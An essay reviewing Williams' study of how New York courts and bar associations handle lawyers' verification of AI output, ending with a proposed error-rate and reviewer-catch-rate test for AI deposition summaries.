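Williams reviewed every document that binds or guides people in New York's justice system on competence with AI and checking its output, to see whether courts and bar associations ask for evidence. The ten sources were the state's competence rule, Opinion 512, court rule Part 161, the courts' interim AI policy for judges and staff, an annual report to the judiciary, four reports or opinions from bar associations, and training materials for lawyers.

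Some of the advice given to lawyers calls for measuring how AI tools perform. Trainers tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. The New York State Bar Association advises legal aid offices to record error rates, hours saved and the share of AI output that reviewers accept the first time. In testimony to the association, two experts from the National Center for State Courts urged courts and lawyers to find or conduct independent tests instead of relying on vendors' claims.

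Most of the evidence they ask for doesn't exist. Williams reports that the association, in its 2026 ethics guidelines, concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable but still tells lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". The general counsel of a legal aid group had to rely on data from medicine to learn how well AI communicates with clients.

The one firm judgment about reliability in the courts' interim policy is that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. But the policy gives no error rate to support distinguishing them from specialist tools, and in Vals AI's October 2025 test ChatGPT was about as accurate as three specialist products. The courts' technology division also approves tools for staff, but approval means only that a tool is technically safe, not that it is good at any particular task.

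The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2025) included a nationwide study of court rules on AI in its annual report. The committee's members are judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve when their regular jobs allow. Williams considers such a committee suited to writing guidance but not to running tests.

| Who asks | What they ask for | Do they ask for an error rate? |
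|---|---|---|
| New York judges who adopt Part 161's model rule | Careful review, no fabricated material | No |
| New York's court system, of its own staff | Approved tools, training, thorough review | No |
| New York State Bar Association, of legal aid offices | Error rates, hours saved, first-time acceptance | Yes, but each office measures its own |
| Buyers who follow the Thomson Reuters guide | Data security, ownership, legal expertise | No, but the guide recommends benchmarks |
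| US insurers, according to Snape and Gallagher | Governance, training, controls | Not mentioned |
| English insurers, according to the Law Gazette | Policies, risk plans, staff use | Not mentioned |

### Process in place of evidence

Williams argues that institutions substitute process for evidence when they can't find any, and identifies six forms this takes. Written policies require staff to verify output but don't specify how much checking a given task needs. In a private pilot, a lawyer tries a tool on a handful of documents and never shares the results. Human review catches some errors and misses others at an unknown rate. Specialists have no settled body of evidence to draw on. With local measurement, each office has to invent its own test, and training can only repeat the other advice.

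In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented cases, one of the firms had a written policy requiring independent verification. The court's response included ordering the lawyer to take AI courses. Testing AI also falls to people with little time or expertise for it, such as legal aid staff. In 2024, a New York judge ran improvised experiments on AI's reliability while deciding a case.

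Williams is too dismissive of process, which can reduce errors even if nobody measures by how much. In the Los Angeles default judgment trial, students without AI caught most of the serious defects, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time than court staff. There is also more evidence than Williams suggests. The paper reviews four studies of legal AI but leaves out the recent benchmarks from Vals AI and Harvey and the Los Angeles trial, which measured how people handled an assistant's mistakes. But none of this evidence would tell a firm how often its own lawyers miss its own tool's errors, which it needs to know to decide how much to check.

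### Appropriate reliance

The rules require what researchers who study how people use AI advice call appropriate reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, defines it as relying on correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Williams reduces this to how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, two rates that a firm could measure for a particular tool and task.

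Both rates, the share of correct statements accepted and the share of errors caught, are necessary because a single average can hide a useless review. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 statements, of which 950 are correct. A reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 errors. A second reviewer accepts 96% of the correct statements and catches 80% of the errors, so she is right about 912 + 40 = 952 statements, or 95.2%. Her average is nearly identical to the first reviewer's, but she lets through only 10 errors instead of 50.

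*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside law, shows how an average can mislead. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. A law firm that measured only the overall share of appropriate decisions might conclude that explanations had improved its checking of AI output.

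Most research on how people rely on AI advice is a poor guide to how lawyers behave. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used novices, such as crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. In 20 studies, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers calculate how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right resisted bad advice. These measures don't apply to a lawyer reviewing an AI draft, because she usually has no earlier answer of her own.

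The interventions that helped in these studies mostly made people think harder, for example by having them get a second opinion. Several kinds of explanation had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that links to sources will make lawyers more careful unless they open the links.

### What sanctions leave out

Sanctions draw attention to the errors that judges can see. New York's model rule mentions only fabricated or fictitious material, and a lawyer or vendor who wants to avoid embarrassment will check for that first. A missing precedent, weak advice or a badly drafted contract is much less likely to lead to a sanction, although a bad contract can cost a client far more than a fake citation.

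Researchers can still test AI drafting if they grade errors by severity. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), four small, cheap models drafted nearly 9,000 contract clauses from prompts covering 22 kinds of clause and 34 ways a clause can fail. A panel of three models scored each clause on nine aspects, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to cause litigation). The worst score became the final one, so good grammar couldn't make up for an unenforceable term.

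Narayanan and Singh found that only 23.9% of the AI-drafted clauses they tested were ready to use, while 22.9% were rated level 4, meaning problematic or possibly unenforceable. One clause capped the vendor's liability but omitted the usual exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. A citation check would not have caught any of these problems. A law firm would likely get better results, because the study used small models and prompts that targeted known weaknesses. People reviewed only about 10% of the output, and one of the three judges was also one of the models being tested.

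Liability may also discourage firms from collecting evidence, since an opponent might obtain a log of the tool's errors. The bar association recommends keeping logs of prompts and outputs, but advises legal aid offices to ask counsel how privilege applies to those logs. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that courts can currently get only evidence of process, such as draft histories and prompt logs.

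### When testing can justify less checking

A lawyer who files a false citation can't excuse it by pointing to the tool's measured error rate, because looking up a case takes seconds. Even if a tool invented only one citation in 10,000, skipping the lookup would save too little time to be worth the risk.

Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check an AI tool's output less once they have tested the tool. This suits bulk work, such as summarising many contracts, when a full check would take nearly as much effort as doing the job by hand and the client can tolerate an occasional error, but it doesn't suit a search for the one clause that could stop a sale.

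The opinion sets no sample size. If the lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or about 29 faulty summaries in the next 500. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors.

The opinion also suggests that a tool built for lawyers may need less checking. That is hard to reconcile with the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% the opinion cites for such tools, so it seems safer to rely on test results than on the type of product.

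Legal argument is harder to check because a lawyer can't find a missing precedent by spot-checking the output. Williams writes that when checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can check, redo the work, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Good measurements of the tool's performance would help her choose and judge how much risk she was accepting.

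### A test for deposition summaries

Summarising depositions is a good task to test because evaluators can check each summary against the transcript. The design below is for a firm or group of firms that wants to use AI summaries in early case preparation. Its numbers are illustrative.

The test set would contain 40 transcripts, including scanned copies, expert witnesses and witnesses who contradict themselves. The nine public transcripts that Farzi and colleagues use, which average about 150 pages at 25 lines a page, would be a start. Two lawyers would separately list the facts that a summary must include, with page and line numbers, and a third would settle disagreements. Having a model list the facts, as Farzi and colleagues do, costs less, but the model may miss the same facts as the tool under test. With 25 required facts per transcript, the set would contain 1,000. If each list takes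 five hours, the two lawyers would need 400 hours in total, so it makes sense to share the cost.

**Errors and severity.** Suppose one witness is a warehouse manager, and the case concerns a forklift with faulty brakes.

| Error | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed or invented testimony | The summary has him admitting that he knew about the brakes, when he denied it | Critical |
| Omitted vital fact | The summary leaves out a written complaint he received a week earlier | Critical |
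| Overstatement | "Repeated" brake failures, when he described two | Serious |
| Wrong reference | The right fact, but with page 84 instead of page 48 | Minor |

Farzi and colleagues' prototype scores each fact as fully present, partly present or missing, and separately checks whether the cited lines support the statement. A model can do most of this scoring if lawyers grade a sample of the same summaries and mostly agree with the model's verdicts. The report should give the rate for each type of error and the worst error in each summary. Lawyers should also summarize some of the transcripts themselves, and their summaries should be scored the same way, to show whether the tool is better or worse than current practice.

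A test of how often reviewers catch errors could have 20 lawyers who normally do this work review six AI summaries each, with the transcript and their usual amount of time. The summaries should average one known critical error each, with some containing none, because reviewers who find errors everywhere will look harder than they would at work. That gives 120 chances to catch an error, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about nine percentage points. Omissions need a separate rate, since reviewers will probably catch fewer of them. The test should also record how many correct statements the reviewers wrongly changed.

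**Threshold.** Set the limit before running the test. The expected number of critical errors left in a summary is roughly

vital facts × tool's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a summary has 25 vital facts, the tool omits or misstates 4% of them, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, an average of 0.4 errors remain per summary (25 × 0.04 × 0.4), and about a third of summaries would contain at least one. To bring that down to one summary in 20, the tool's error rate would have to be 0.5% with the same reviewers, or 1% if they caught 80% of errors. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.5%, the tool could get no more than one of the 1,000 test facts wrong. If more than one in 20 of the lawyers' own summaries contain an error, the firm might reasonably accept a looser limit. Testimony quoted in a court filing needs a stricter rule, under which someone checks every quotation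 against the cited page.

The firm should run the same transcripts again whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions, and every three months in case the vendor doesn't announce a change. The contract should require notice of changes and bar the vendor from training on the test set. Rerunning the tool takes little effort, but the firm should also repeat the reviewer test if the mix of errors changes. If a new model halved the error rate to 2% but its mistakes were so hard to spot that reviewers caught fewer than one in five, the finished summaries would contain more errors than before.
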